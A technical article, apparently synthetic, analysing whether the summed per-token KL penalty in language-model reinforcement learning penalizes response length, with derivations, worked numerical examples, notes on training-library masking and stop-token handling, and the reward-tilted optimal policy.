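# The per-token KL penalty in language-model reinforcement learning: does it charge for extra steps?

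## Time costs, reference models and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring the outcomes of its actions with a reward and making high-scoring actions more likely. Developers apply it to language models late in training, once the models can already predict text and follow instructions. They often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's word choices depart from those of a frozen earlier copy. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training code usually computes it for each token (a word or piece of a word) and adds up the results over the whole response. It is hard to say whether this sum penalizes length, though having one term per token makes it look as if it does.

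### One response as an episode

An episode in RL is one complete attempt at a task. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes episodes for language models. The episode begins with a prompt, such as a maths problem. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the longer text. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything generated so far, and the action is the next token. The episode ends when the software draws the stop token, which closes the response, or when the response reaches a length cap. The task reward is given only at the end, as a single number for the whole response.

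In RL, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Here the policy is the model under training. The stop token is in its vocabulary like any other token, so a response continues only as long as the policy samples other tokens.

### Discounting and step costs

RL has two usual ways of making delay costly. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step that passes before it arrives. If the only reward R comes at the last of T tokens, its value from the start of the episode is

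return = γ^(T−1) · R

The alternative is to subtract a fixed amount c from the reward at every step, which gives R − cT over T steps. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto use the example of reaching the top of a hill as quickly as possible, where taking the fewest steps gives the highest return.

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, and compare one that takes 100 tokens with one that takes 10,000.

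| | Right after 100 tokens | Right after 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, no step charge | 1 | 1 |
| γ = 0.9999, no step charge | 0.990 | 0.368 |
| γ = 1, charge of 0.0001 per token | 0.990 | 0 |

The top row is the normal case for language models. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1, and developers rarely try other values. The task reward then doesn't favor the answer that is a hundred times shorter.

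Both remedies have side effects, which may be part of why few people use them. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a step charge is the worse of the two, because a model can learn to cut its response short instead of solving the problem. With the numbers above, an attempt of 10,000 tokens with an even chance of success has an expected return of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 under the step charge, so the model does better by stopping at once, for a return of about zero. Under the discount, the same attempt has an expected return of 0.18, so it is still worth making. The problem with discounting is that it shrinks distant rewards until they hardly influence early choices. In the experiments of *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), lowering the discount factor on the correctness reward made the model quickly abandon any approach that did not look likely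 to give a right answer immediately, and performance fell when the factor was too low.

A very mild discount looks better, at least in theory. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats reasoning as a shortest-path problem, with a reward only for a correct final answer. Its central result is that policies that stay optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1 have the highest achievable probability of success and, among all policies that reach it, the shortest expected length. The method also includes a KL penalty towards a reference that changes during training, but it does not rely on that penalty to shorten the reasoning.

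Most recipes have no such discount. Apart from the length cap, the KL penalty is often the only part of the standard objective with a term for every token, so it could serve as the missing penalty on extra steps.

### The penalty in numbers

The reference model is the frozen model against which training compares the policy, usually the one training started from. Write π for the policy, ρ for the reference model and s for a prefix. The per-token KL after that prefix is

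KL(π(·|s) ‖ ρ(·|s)) = Σ π(a|s) · ln [π(a|s) / ρ(a|s)]

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a sense of its size, a policy that always picks a token to which the reference model gives probability 0.37 is one nat away from it at that prefix.

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. After some prefix, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The term for A is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.376 and the term for B is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.183, so the KL is 0.193 nats. If the policy had also given each token 0.5, both logarithms would be zero and so would the KL. For any other probabilities, the KL is positive.

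The coefficient β converts nats into units of reward. With β = 0.1, the penalty for the shift in the example is 0.019, about two per cent of the reward for a right answer.

Real vocabularies are far larger, and code commonly looks only at the token the policy actually drew. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual form: β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for that one token, charged at that token, with the reward model's score added at the end. In the example the log-ratio is 0.470 if the draw is A and −0.916 if it is B. A single token can therefore earn a rebate, although the average over draws is still 0.193. (Other estimates exist, and the choice among them affects what the model learns.)

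For whole responses, the objective that training tries to maximize is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ ρ(·|x))

where x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward. The KL term is now the sequence KL, the divergence between the two models' distributions over complete responses. With γ = 1 it equals the expected sum of the per-token KLs along the response, as Brown and colleagues note, which is why code can collect it one token at a time. A sequence KL of 5 nats at β = 0.1 costs 0.5, or half a right answer.

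The order of the two models in the KL divergence matters because the average is over tokens sampled from the policy. The penalty is therefore large when the policy gives substantial probability to tokens that are improbable under the reference model, a property Lambert highlights in *Regularization*. Tokens that the policy has almost stopped producing add little to the penalty.

### From control theory to RLHF

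The idea predates language models. In 2006 Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, described a system that moves at random between states when left alone, and a controller that can change the probabilities of its moves. The cost of each step has two parts:

cost = q(state) + KL(controlled moves ‖ uncontrolled moves)

The KL cost is zero exactly when the controller leaves the system alone, so any cost for time itself has to come from a separate term, q, the cost of being in a state. Todorov's method for finding shortest paths relies on this separation. It gives every state outside the destination the same cost, then makes that cost so large that the KL cost is negligible by comparison.

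*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) brought KL control to models that generate sequences. They first trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, kept a frozen copy, and then used RL to teach the network some rules of melody. They worried that RL would overwrite what the network had learned from real music, and this happened in a version trained on the rules alone. The frozen copy gave that version's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about what random choice among the 38 possible actions would score. The KL-penalized versions stayed closer to the data and still cut excessive repetition from 63 per cent of notes to almost none.

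Jaques and colleagues compared the KL penalty with the simplest way to keep a model near the data, which is to reward each token with its log-probability under the frozen copy, ln ρ. This reward is never positive, so it penalizes every token whose outcome is uncertain, even when the policy copies the reference model exactly. If each token is a choice between two equally probable options, the penalty is 0.69 nats per token, and the total grows with length. The KL penalty also subtracts ln π, which cancels ln ρ for the copying policy. Jaques and colleagues valued this extra term because it keeps the output varied. It also means that the policy is penalized for departing from the reference model rather than for every uncertain token.

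They still discounted future rewards, with γ at 0.5 for melodies and 0.95 for a second task, generating molecules. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set γ to 1. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of several texts people would prefer. They said the penalty was meant to keep the output varied and to keep the policy within the range of texts on which the reward model could be trusted. In the style tasks, it was also meant to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, since the human raters judged only style.

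That list does not include brevity, and other parts of the set-up controlled length. Style continuations ran to 24 tokens. Summaries could run to 75, and any without a line break between tokens 55 and 75 received a fixed score of −1. For the summaries, β was fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the style tasks, an automatic controller adjusted β to hold the sequence KL near 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing, or about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. Responses had so little room to grow that these experiments could hardly have revealed a step cost in the penalty, if there was one.

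This procedure became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the instruction-following model against the reward model. The reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized too hard against it can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language or nonsense. Developers call this over-optimization. The KL penalty is still the most popular guard against it, and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026.

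### PPO, GRPO and verifiable rewards

Ziegler and colleagues optimized their policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which became the standard algorithm for RLHF. PPO alternates between generating responses with the current policy and updating the policy on them. A value function, trained alongside the policy, predicts the remaining return from each prefix. Tokens that turn out better than predicted become more probable, and a clipping rule limits the size of each update by removing the incentive to move far from the policy that generated the batch. The KL penalty, which RLHF with PPO normally puts in the reward, limits the policy's total distance from a fixed reference model.

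Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the group. If two of eight responses are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right ones score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, before GRPO rescales the differences by their spread. A right answer gets the same score at 100 tokens as at 10,000. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* that GRPO also popularized putting the penalty directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes by differentiation. Moving the penalty there changes how training updates the model.

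A verifiable reward comes from a check instead of a reward model. In the maths tasks that Shah and colleagues study, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known solution, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can be a set of tests. Lambert observes in *Lecture 10* that such a reward is much harder to over-optimize than a learned one. Many recipes that use verifiable rewards now have a small KL penalty or none.

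### Two readings of the sum

One reading treats the summed penalty as a step cost. Per-token KL is never negative, so on average an added token either raises the total or leaves it unchanged. A trained policy differs at least slightly from its reference model nearly everywhere. The product of β and the average per-token KL then serves as c in R − cT. On this view, the penalty should shorten responses, and removing it should lengthen them.

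On the rival reading, the penalty depends only on how far the policy's action probabilities differ from the reference model's. Extra length does not itself add to it. This is the older view of the KL term, which Todorov (2014) describes in his lecture slides as a penalty for pushing a system away from its passive dynamics. A policy that matches the reference model could generate 10,000 tokens and incur no penalty, while one that forces a stop after ten tokens, where the reference model would be unlikely to stop, would incur a large one.

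The example with the two-token vocabulary shows how both views can seem right. If the response runs for a second token and the policy again gives 0.8 and 0.2 where the reference model gives 0.5 and 0.5, the sum doubles to 0.386 nats. If the two models agree at the second token, the sum stays at 0.193 nats, even though the response is one token longer.

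## What the summed penalty charges for, token by token

Every response in the two-token example had the same length, but in training the policy determines when a response ends, and so how many terms the sum has. To calculate what the penalty charges for length, we therefore have to include the stop token.

### From whole responses to single tokens

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write s_t for the prefix before token y_t, and count the stop token as the last of the T tokens. The log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the response is then a sum:

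ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] = Σ ln [π(y_t|s_t) / ρ(y_t|s_t)]

The sequence KL is the average of the left side over responses that the policy generates. On the right side, hold a prefix fixed and average over the policy's next token. The result is, by definition, the per-token KL at that prefix. Averaging over the prefixes that the policy visits gives the chain rule, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state for responses of random length T:

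KL(π(·|x) ‖ ρ(·|x)) = E[ Σ KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ ρ(·|s_t)) ], with t running from 1 to T

The random length of responses isn't a problem, because the sum can run past the end of a response without changing. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) treats the end of a response as a state that the text cannot leave. Once the stop token appears, both models produce only further stop tokens, with probability 1, so every later log-ratio is ln 1 = 0.

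A small case confirms the rule. Suppose the model has two chances to choose between writing a word and stopping, and a length cap ends the response after two words. The reference model gives each option 0.5 every time, while the policy writes with probability 0.8 and stops with probability 0.2. There are three possible responses:

| Response | Policy | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0.20 | 0.50 |
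| One word, then stop | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Two words | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The KL between these two columns is 0.347 nats, and the per-token terms add up to the same total. The first choice contributes 0.193 nats. The second has the same KL, but only 80 per cent of responses reach it, so it contributes 0.154 nats.

A policy that copies the reference model's probabilities exactly can write a thousand more tokens without adding to the total penalty, because the penalty on a token is zero when the two models assign it the same probability.

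Copying the reference model here means matching its probabilities, which is stricter than writing text that is likely under it. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the policy picks it every time, the penalty for that token is ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats, even though the text looks ordinary.

### Charges and credits on single draws

Training code can turn the one token drawn at each prefix into an estimate of the per-token KL in several ways, of which two matter most here:

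K1 = ln [π(a|s) / ρ(a|s)]

K3 = ln [π(a|s) / ρ(a|s)] + ρ(a|s) / π(a|s) − 1

K1 is the plain log-ratio. The extra part of K3 averages zero over the policy's draws, so both estimates have the right mean, as Tang and Munos explain. K3 is the version in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of GRPO in TRL, an open-source training library. With policy probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 against 0.5 and 0.5, the estimates are:

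| Token drawn | Probability under the policy | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.470 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.916 | 0.584 |
| Average | | 0.193 | 0.193 |

Each token's K3 penalty is zero or positive, whereas K1 can be negative, so the summed K3 penalty never falls as the response grows. That makes K3 look even more like a penalty for each extra step, but it too is zero when both models give the token the same probability.

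Credits can outweigh charges over a whole response, and Amini and colleagues note that the plain estimate of the sequence KL is sometimes negative. Large net credits are rare, however. The ratio ρ/π for a whole response averages at most 1 over the policy's draws, so by Markov's inequality the chance of a net credit of c nats or more is at most e^(−c). For 3 nats that is about 5 per cent. The bound does not depend on the response's length, so a policy cannot accumulate credit by writing more.

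Amini and colleagues avoid negative estimates by computing the exact KL over the vocabulary at each prefix of a sampled response and summing the results. This estimate has the same mean as the plain one, and its variance is never larger.

### Stopping as an action

Each next-token distribution includes a probability of stopping. Let the reference model stop with probability p at some prefix, and the policy with probability q. The per-token KL then splits exactly into two parts:

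per-token KL = d(q, p) + (1 − q) · (KL between the two models' choices of token, given that they continue)

d(q, p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The d term penalizes changes in when responses end, and the rest penalizes changes in what they contain, weighted by the probability that another token follows.

Suppose a model has just finished answering a question. The reference model would stop here with probability 0.99, but the policy is certain to continue (q = 0). The charge is then ln(1/0.01) = ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

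The penalty for the extra text after that depends on the reference model's probabilities at the new prefixes. If the policy begins to check its answer, the reference model may be very unlikely to stop partway through the check. If the policy copies the reference model from then on, 200 extra tokens add 4.6 nats in total. If the policy is instead padding a finished answer, the reference model might still give the stop token a probability of 0.99 after every added token. Each of the 200 tokens then adds 4.6 nats, for a total of 921 nats. With β = 0.001, the penalty for the check is 0.0046 of the reward for a right answer, and the penalty for the padding is 0.92 of it.

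The same penalty applies to stopping early. A policy that stops with probability 1 where the reference model would stop with probability 0.01 also incurs a penalty of 4.6 nats, but only once, because stopping ends the episode.

At most prefixes, not stopping adds almost nothing to the penalty. In the middle of a sentence, the reference model might give the stop token a probability of 0.0001. Never stopping there adds about 0.0001 nats per token, or 0.1 nats over a thousand such tokens.

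### A reference model with a constant chance of stopping

To put a price on length alone, suppose that the reference model stops with the same probability p at every token, that the policy stops with probability q, and that the two agree on everything else. Mean lengths, counting the stop token, are 1/p and 1/q. The policy makes 1/q stopping decisions on average and pays d(q, p) for each, so the sequence KL is

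KL = ln(q/p) + [(1 − q)/q] · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

If the policy's mean length is k times the reference model's, then q = p/k. When both probabilities are small, the formula reduces to

KL ≈ k − 1 − ln k

The table converts this to reward at two values of β. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. For comparison, the last column shows how a step cost of 0.0001 per token would change if the reference model's mean length were 1,000 tokens.

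| Mean length, relative to the reference model | KL in nats | Charge at β = 0.1 | Charge at β = 0.001 | Change in step cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.40 | 0.14 | 0.0014 | −0.09 |
| Half | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0.0002 | −0.05 |
| Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double | 0.31 | 0.031 | 0.0003 | +0.10 |
| Ten times | 6.70 | 0.67 | 0.0067 | +0.90 |
| A hundred times | 94.4 | 9.4 | 0.094 | +9.90 |

Shortening responses increases the KL penalty, whereas it would reduce a per-step penalty. The KL penalty is 0.19 nats for a policy that halves the length of its responses and 1.40 nats for one that cuts it to a tenth. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the KL penalty implicitly penalizes extra steps.

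Shortening responses still incurs a smaller summed penalty than lengthening them by the same factor. With p = 0.01, a policy that halves the mean length diverges from the reference model by 0.0039 nats per decision, compared with 0.0015 for a policy that doubles it. But the halving policy makes an average of 50 decisions per response instead of 200, which more than offsets its larger divergence per decision.

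The KL depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two mean lengths. Increasing the mean from 100 tokens to 200 gives a KL of about 0.31 nats, and so does increasing it from 10,000 to 20,000. A fixed penalty of 0.0001 per token would add 0.01 for the first change and 1 for the second.

The step-cost reading does better for very large increases. When k is large, the term k − 1 dominates and the charge grows almost in proportion to length. The policy then departs a little from the reference model's stopping probability at every one of a great many tokens. (Departures in wording can accumulate in the same way.)

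These figures are the lowest possible for this reference model, because a policy with a constant stopping probability has the smallest KL of all policies with the same mean length. Sampling four responses from the reference model and keeping the longest also lengthens responses, roughly doubling the mean, but has a higher KL. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a general bound on the KL from picking the best of K samples, ln K − (K − 1)/K, which is 0.64 nats for four samples. The bound holds for any reference model and is the same whether the samples run to 100 tokens or 10,000.

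Fixing the length exactly incurs a much larger penalty. With p = 0.01, a policy whose responses always have exactly 100 tokens has the same mean length as the reference model, but its penalty is 5.6 nats. Doubling the length to exactly 200 tokens raises the penalty by only one nat, to 6.6, so most of the penalty comes from removing the variation in length.

A constant stopping probability is a simplification, because in real text the opening may largely determine how long a response will be. Suppose the reference model's first token leads to a 100-token answer with probability 0.9 and to a 1,000-token worked solution with probability 0.1. A policy that always begins the worked solution and then copies the reference model incurs a penalty of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, at the first token and none at the other 999.

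### What counts as a step

Language models increasingly work as agents, which can use tools such as a calculator or a web search. The model writes a tool call, software runs the tool and appends the output to the text, and the model continues from there. An episode can include many such turns.

The chain rule splits the probability of the whole episode into factors for the model's tokens and factors for the tools' outputs. Given the same call in the same situation, a tool has the same distribution of outputs whichever model wrote the call. The tool factors are therefore identical for the policy and the reference model and cancel in the ratio, so the penalty includes only the tokens that the policy chose.

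In an example from Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), a model asks a calculator for 2 + 2. The complete call takes 21 tokens, including the one that closes the model's turn. The software then adds 18 tokens to deliver the answer (4) and open the next turn. The penalty should apply only to the 21 tokens the model generated.

The sum also excludes the time a tool takes to run. A call that starts a six-hour computation adds the same penalty as one that returns at once, provided the reference model gives both calls the same probability. Penalizing agents for time would require a separate term in the reward.

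The sum also doesn't depend on what the call does. If the policy is certain to write a particular command, then by the chain rule the total charge is −ln of the probability that the reference model gives to the whole command, however many tokens it contains. For a command of 21 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95 under the reference model, the charge is about 1.1 nats, whether the command reads a database or deletes it. Even if the reference model gives the whole command a probability of one in a million, the charge is only 13.8 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.014 at β = 0.001. A small KL penalty will therefore do little to discourage an action with bad consequences unless the reference model is extremely unlikely to take that action.

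Conversely, the penalty can apply to differences that no reader would notice. A tokenizer, which converts text to tokens, may have one token for "hello" and also separate tokens for "he" and "llo". The penalty compares token sequences, so it would penalize a policy for using the two tokens where the reference model almost always used the single one, even though the text is identical.

### Masks and stop tokens in training code

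Libraries exclude tool output with a mask, a list that marks which tokens count. *Agent Loop*, a page in the documentation of verl, another open-source training library, describes a mask that is 1 for tokens the model generated and 0 for tool responses. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.transforms.kl* instead sets both models' log-probabilities to zero by default on every token outside the assistant's turns. It then subtracts K1 times a coefficient from the reward at each token.

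This default works only when the code receives the conversation as structured messages. For plain text or token input, the current version requires the user to switch the masking off. Log-ratios for tool output then stay in the sum unless other code removes them. They should not be included, because the policy did not choose those tokens. Their average is not necessarily a KL divergence and can be negative.

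Published response lengths may also exclude tool tokens. TRL's length metrics count only non-tool tokens, so an agent that reads long web pages can have a short mean completion length.

The stop token is normally part of the sequence. In the calculator example, the software records the model's final answer, "4.", as three tokens, the last of which is the stop token that closes the turn. PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.truncate sequence at first stop token* describes a function that overwrites everything after the first stop token but keeps the stop token itself.

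Responses in a batch differ in length, so software fills out the shorter ones with a padding token. If a tokenizer has no padding token, TRL uses the stop token instead. Code that identifies padding by token number could then discard the real stop token too, leaving it out of the summed penalty. PyTorch's older KL transform raises an error when the two models' lists of log-probabilities differ in length, and the error message lists confusion between padding and stop tokens as one possible reason.

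If a bug in the handling of padding drops the stop token from the sum, the KL penalty could become the penalty on length that it otherwise only appears to be. In the example with constant stopping probabilities, the term −ln k comes entirely from the stop token. Without it, the expected sum of K1 is about k − 1. The penalty for doubling the mean length would rise from 0.31 nats to 1 nat, and halving it would bring a reward of 0.5 nats instead of a penalty of 0.19. At β = 0.1 and a mean of 1,000 tokens, this formula reproduces the step-cost column of the table exactly.

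When a response reaches the length cap without a stop token, the software cuts it off. The cut is not one of the policy's actions and would have happened under the reference model too, so it adds nothing to the KL.

Agents that edit their own history are harder to handle. Long-running coding agents, for example, replace dozens of past turns with a summary when they run short of context. The later tokens then follow a prefix that the policy never generated as one continuous text. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last edit as part of the prompt and masking it. Out of tens of thousands of tokens, training may then use only the last few hundred, and a KL term in the loss covers only those.

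## Response length under the best policy for the penalized objective

A longer or shorter response can be worth its penalty if its reward is high enough. To see which lengths the penalized objective favors, we need the policy that maximizes J, which combines reward and penalty.

### The reward-tilted reference model

For any β above zero, that policy has a simple formula. Take each response's probability under the reference model, multiply it by exp(r/β), and divide by a constant Z that makes the results add up to 1:

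π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

The proof is short. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the objective as

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Substituting ln ρ = ln π* − r/β + ln Z into the KL penalty cancels the rewards and reduces the objective to β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum.

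The token count T appears nowhere in the formula. Two responses with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model, even if one is ten times as long. Adding up all responses of T tokens gives the distribution of lengths:

P*(T) = P_ρ(T) · E_ρ[exp(r/β) | T] / Z

Here P_ρ(T) is the reference model's probability of writing a response of T tokens, and the expectation is the average multiplier among its responses of that length. Z is the average multiplier over all its responses. A length becomes more common if its average multiplier is above Z and less common if it is below. If the average is the same at every length, the distribution of lengths doesn't change.

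If the reward is constant, the multiplier cancels against Z, and the optimum is the reference model itself. Subtracting c per token from the reward would add a factor of exp(−cT/β) to the formula. At c = 0.0001 and β = 0.001, each added token would multiply a response's probability by 0.905, and 100 added tokens would make it about 22,000 times less probable. The KL penalty adds no such factor, so it creates no general pressure towards brevity at the optimum.

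With a right-or-wrong reward, the average multiplier at each length depends only on the reference model's accuracy at that length. With graded rewards, the spread of rewards at each length also matters. Suppose short answers always score 0.5, while long ones score 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both average 0.5, but at β = 0.1 the average multiplier is 148 for short answers and about 11,000 for long ones. The best policy therefore shifts probability toward long answers, because they sometimes get the top score.

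### A worked example

Suppose the reference model answers a maths question in 100 tokens 80 per cent of the time and in 1,000 tokens the rest of the time. The short answers are right in 20 per cent of cases and the long ones in 60 per cent. Right short answers then make up 16 per cent of all responses and right long answers 12 per cent, for an overall accuracy of 28 per cent. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum is:

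| β | Right answers | 1,000-token answers | Mean length in tokens | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 28% | 20% | 280 | 0 |
| 1 | 51% | 27% | 347 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 35% | 412 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 42% | 481 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 43% | 486 | 1.27 |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | 100% | 43% | 486 | 1.27 |

As β approaches zero, the probability of a wrong answer does too, and the right answers keep their original proportions. The limit is the reference model conditioned on the answer being right, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. He proves that it has the smallest KL of any policy that always answers correctly. Long answers make up 12 of every 28 right ones, or 43 per cent. Each right answer is 1/0.28 times as probable as it was under the reference model, so the KL is ln(1/0.28), or 1.27 nats.

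The filtered model requires no training. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a procedure that samples from the reference model until a response meets a threshold. If the threshold is a right answer, the procedure produces exactly the filtered model's distribution, after an average of 3.6 attempts in the example.

The token counts don't affect the KL. If the long answers ran to 10,000 tokens, the mean length would rise from 2,080 to 4,343 tokens, and the KL would still be 1.27 nats. Whether the mean length rises or falls depends on whether the long or short answers are more accurate. If the short answers were right 60 per cent of the time and the long ones 20 per cent, the mean length would fall from 280 tokens to 169 in the limit. If both were equally accurate, it would stay at 280.

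Reducing β below 0.1 changes almost nothing in the example, because the multiplier for a right answer is already about 22,000. Hard prompts are an exception. If the reference model is right once in a million attempts, the optimal policy is right about 2 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and practically always at β = 0.001, so response length on such prompts can still change a good deal between those two values.

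The formula also gives a way to check real training runs. At any β, the right answers to a given prompt should have the same distribution of lengths as the reference model's right answers to it. If they have become longer, the policy is not at this optimum. (The check has to go prompt by prompt, since training may add right answers mostly on prompts that need long ones.)

### The stop token at the optimum

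Brown and colleagues write the same optimal policy token by token. It multiplies the reference probability of each next token by an exponential of how much that token improves the expected outcome, including future penalties. For a right-or-wrong reward and β close to zero, the multiplier is the reference model's chance of reaching a correct answer once the token is added, divided by its chance beforehand.

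Suppose the reference model has written a wrong answer. It stops there with probability 0.9, and if it continues, it corrects the answer with probability 0.2. Stopping guarantees a reward of zero, so as β approaches zero, the optimal policy's probability of continuing approaches 1. Always continuing adds ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3 nats, to the KL term, which is negligible when multiplied by a small β.

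If the answer was correct, and continuing would make it wrong 5 per cent of the time, the optimal policy stops with probability 0.905 instead of 0.9. The reward therefore makes the policy much less likely to stop after a wrong answer and slightly more likely to stop after a correct one. Whether responses get longer overall depends on how often each case occurs.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

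*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

In the example, the evidence is that the answer is right. The prior odds of a long answer are 1 to 4. Long answers are three times as likely to be right, and for that reason alone the odds rise to 3 to 4, which is again a probability of 43 per cent.

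The reference model still matters, because the optimum shifts towards the response lengths it usually produces. If the penalty appears to keep responses short, the reason may be that the reference model already tends to write short answers.

Korbak and colleagues also use this view to explain why the penalty is needed. Maximizing reward alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring responses, whereas a Bayesian update preserves the variety of the prior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof of the result for an agent's whole trajectory, not just for single answers.

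### Length when β is zero

The formula for π* divides by β, so it no longer applies when β is exactly zero. The objective is then just the expected reward. As Dymetman points out, with a right-or-wrong reward every policy that is always right scores 1, including one that repeats a single right answer forever. Three such policies in the example are:

| Policy | Mean length in tokens | KL in nats | Charge at β = 0.001 |
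|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the reference model's proportions | 486 | 1.27 | 0.0013 |
| Right short answers only | 100 | 1.83 | 0.0018 |
| Right long answers only | 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.0021 |

The first policy scores highest for any β above zero, but at β = 0.001 it beats the policy that gives only long answers by just 0.0008 of the reward for a right answer. Noise in training could easily obscure this difference.

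At β = 0 even that difference disappears, and any mean length from 100 to 1,000 tokens is equally good. Length still affects the objective where it changes how often the policy is right, but right answers score the same whatever their length. So if responses grow after a developer removes the penalty, the objective can explain the growth only where longer answers are more accurate. Any further growth must come from how training moves among equally good policies.

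### Selecting responses by length

Mudgal and colleagues tested a reward that favors length directly, using a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, on Reddit conversations. Their reward was ln(T/1024), where T is the response's length, so exp(r/β) is proportional to a power of T. If the reference model has a small constant chance of stopping at each token, the optimal policy at β = 1 doubles the mean length and has a KL of 0.42 nats, slightly above the minimum of 0.31 nats needed to double it.

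A simpler method is to sample n responses and keep the longest. The bound already given for picking the best of several samples, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is 1.84 nats for n = 16. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is only an upper bound on the KL, though some earlier papers, including Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Hilton and Gao (2022), had treated it as exact. To prove this, they order all possible responses from worst to best on a scale from 0 to 1, where each response occupies an interval as wide as its reference probability. Sampling a response is then equivalent to picking a uniformly random point on the scale, and keeping the best of n is equivalent to taking the highest of n such points. The density of the highest point is n·v^(n−1), and its KL from the uniform density is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. Treating all the points in an interval as one response can only reduce the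 KL.

The proof assumes that no two responses have the same reward, but responses can be equally long. The argument still works if the procedure keeps the first one when there is a tie, because the KL then depends only on the distribution of lengths.

The bound can be far from the true value when there are few distinct outcomes. In the two-length example, the longest of 16 samples is a 1,000-token answer 97 per cent of the time, which gives a KL of 1.44 nats. The KL cannot exceed ln 5 (1.61 nats), the KL of always giving a long answer, however many samples the procedure draws.

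The same bound applies to keeping the shortest response. If a reference model has a constant chance of stopping at each token and a mean length of 1,000 tokens, the longest of 16 samples averages about 3,400 tokens and the shortest about 63, but selecting either one gives a KL of about 1.84 nats. Compared with its average under the reference model, a fixed penalty of 0.0001 per token would be 0.24 higher for the longest response and 0.09 lower for the shortest.

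Selecting more often does increase the bound. Mudgal and colleagues also tested a method that picks the best continuation block by block, and their bound for it is the single-selection bound multiplied by the number of blocks. Choosing the best of four in each of 32 blocks, instead of once for the whole response, raises the bound from 0.64 nats to about 20.

### How close training gets to the optimum

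These results describe the best possible policy, which a trained network may not reach. In the experiment with length as the reward, Mudgal and colleagues found that best-of-n selection had a better trade-off between reward and KL than policies trained with PPO and a KL penalty. No policy can earn more reward than π* at the same KL, so the PPO policies were not optimal. The true gap between them and π* may be larger than the experiment showed, because the KL used for best-of-n was an upper bound.

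Dymetman gives two reasons for such gaps. The network may be unable to represent the optimum, or training may fail to find it. He illustrates the first with three-token responses from a vocabulary of three, where a response is right if its first and last tokens match. The policy conditions only on the previous token, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model. At β = 0.2 it put 97 per cent of its probability on the three responses that repeat one token throughout, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on one of them. The filtered model gives about 49 per cent to the other six right answers, which the policy rarely produced.

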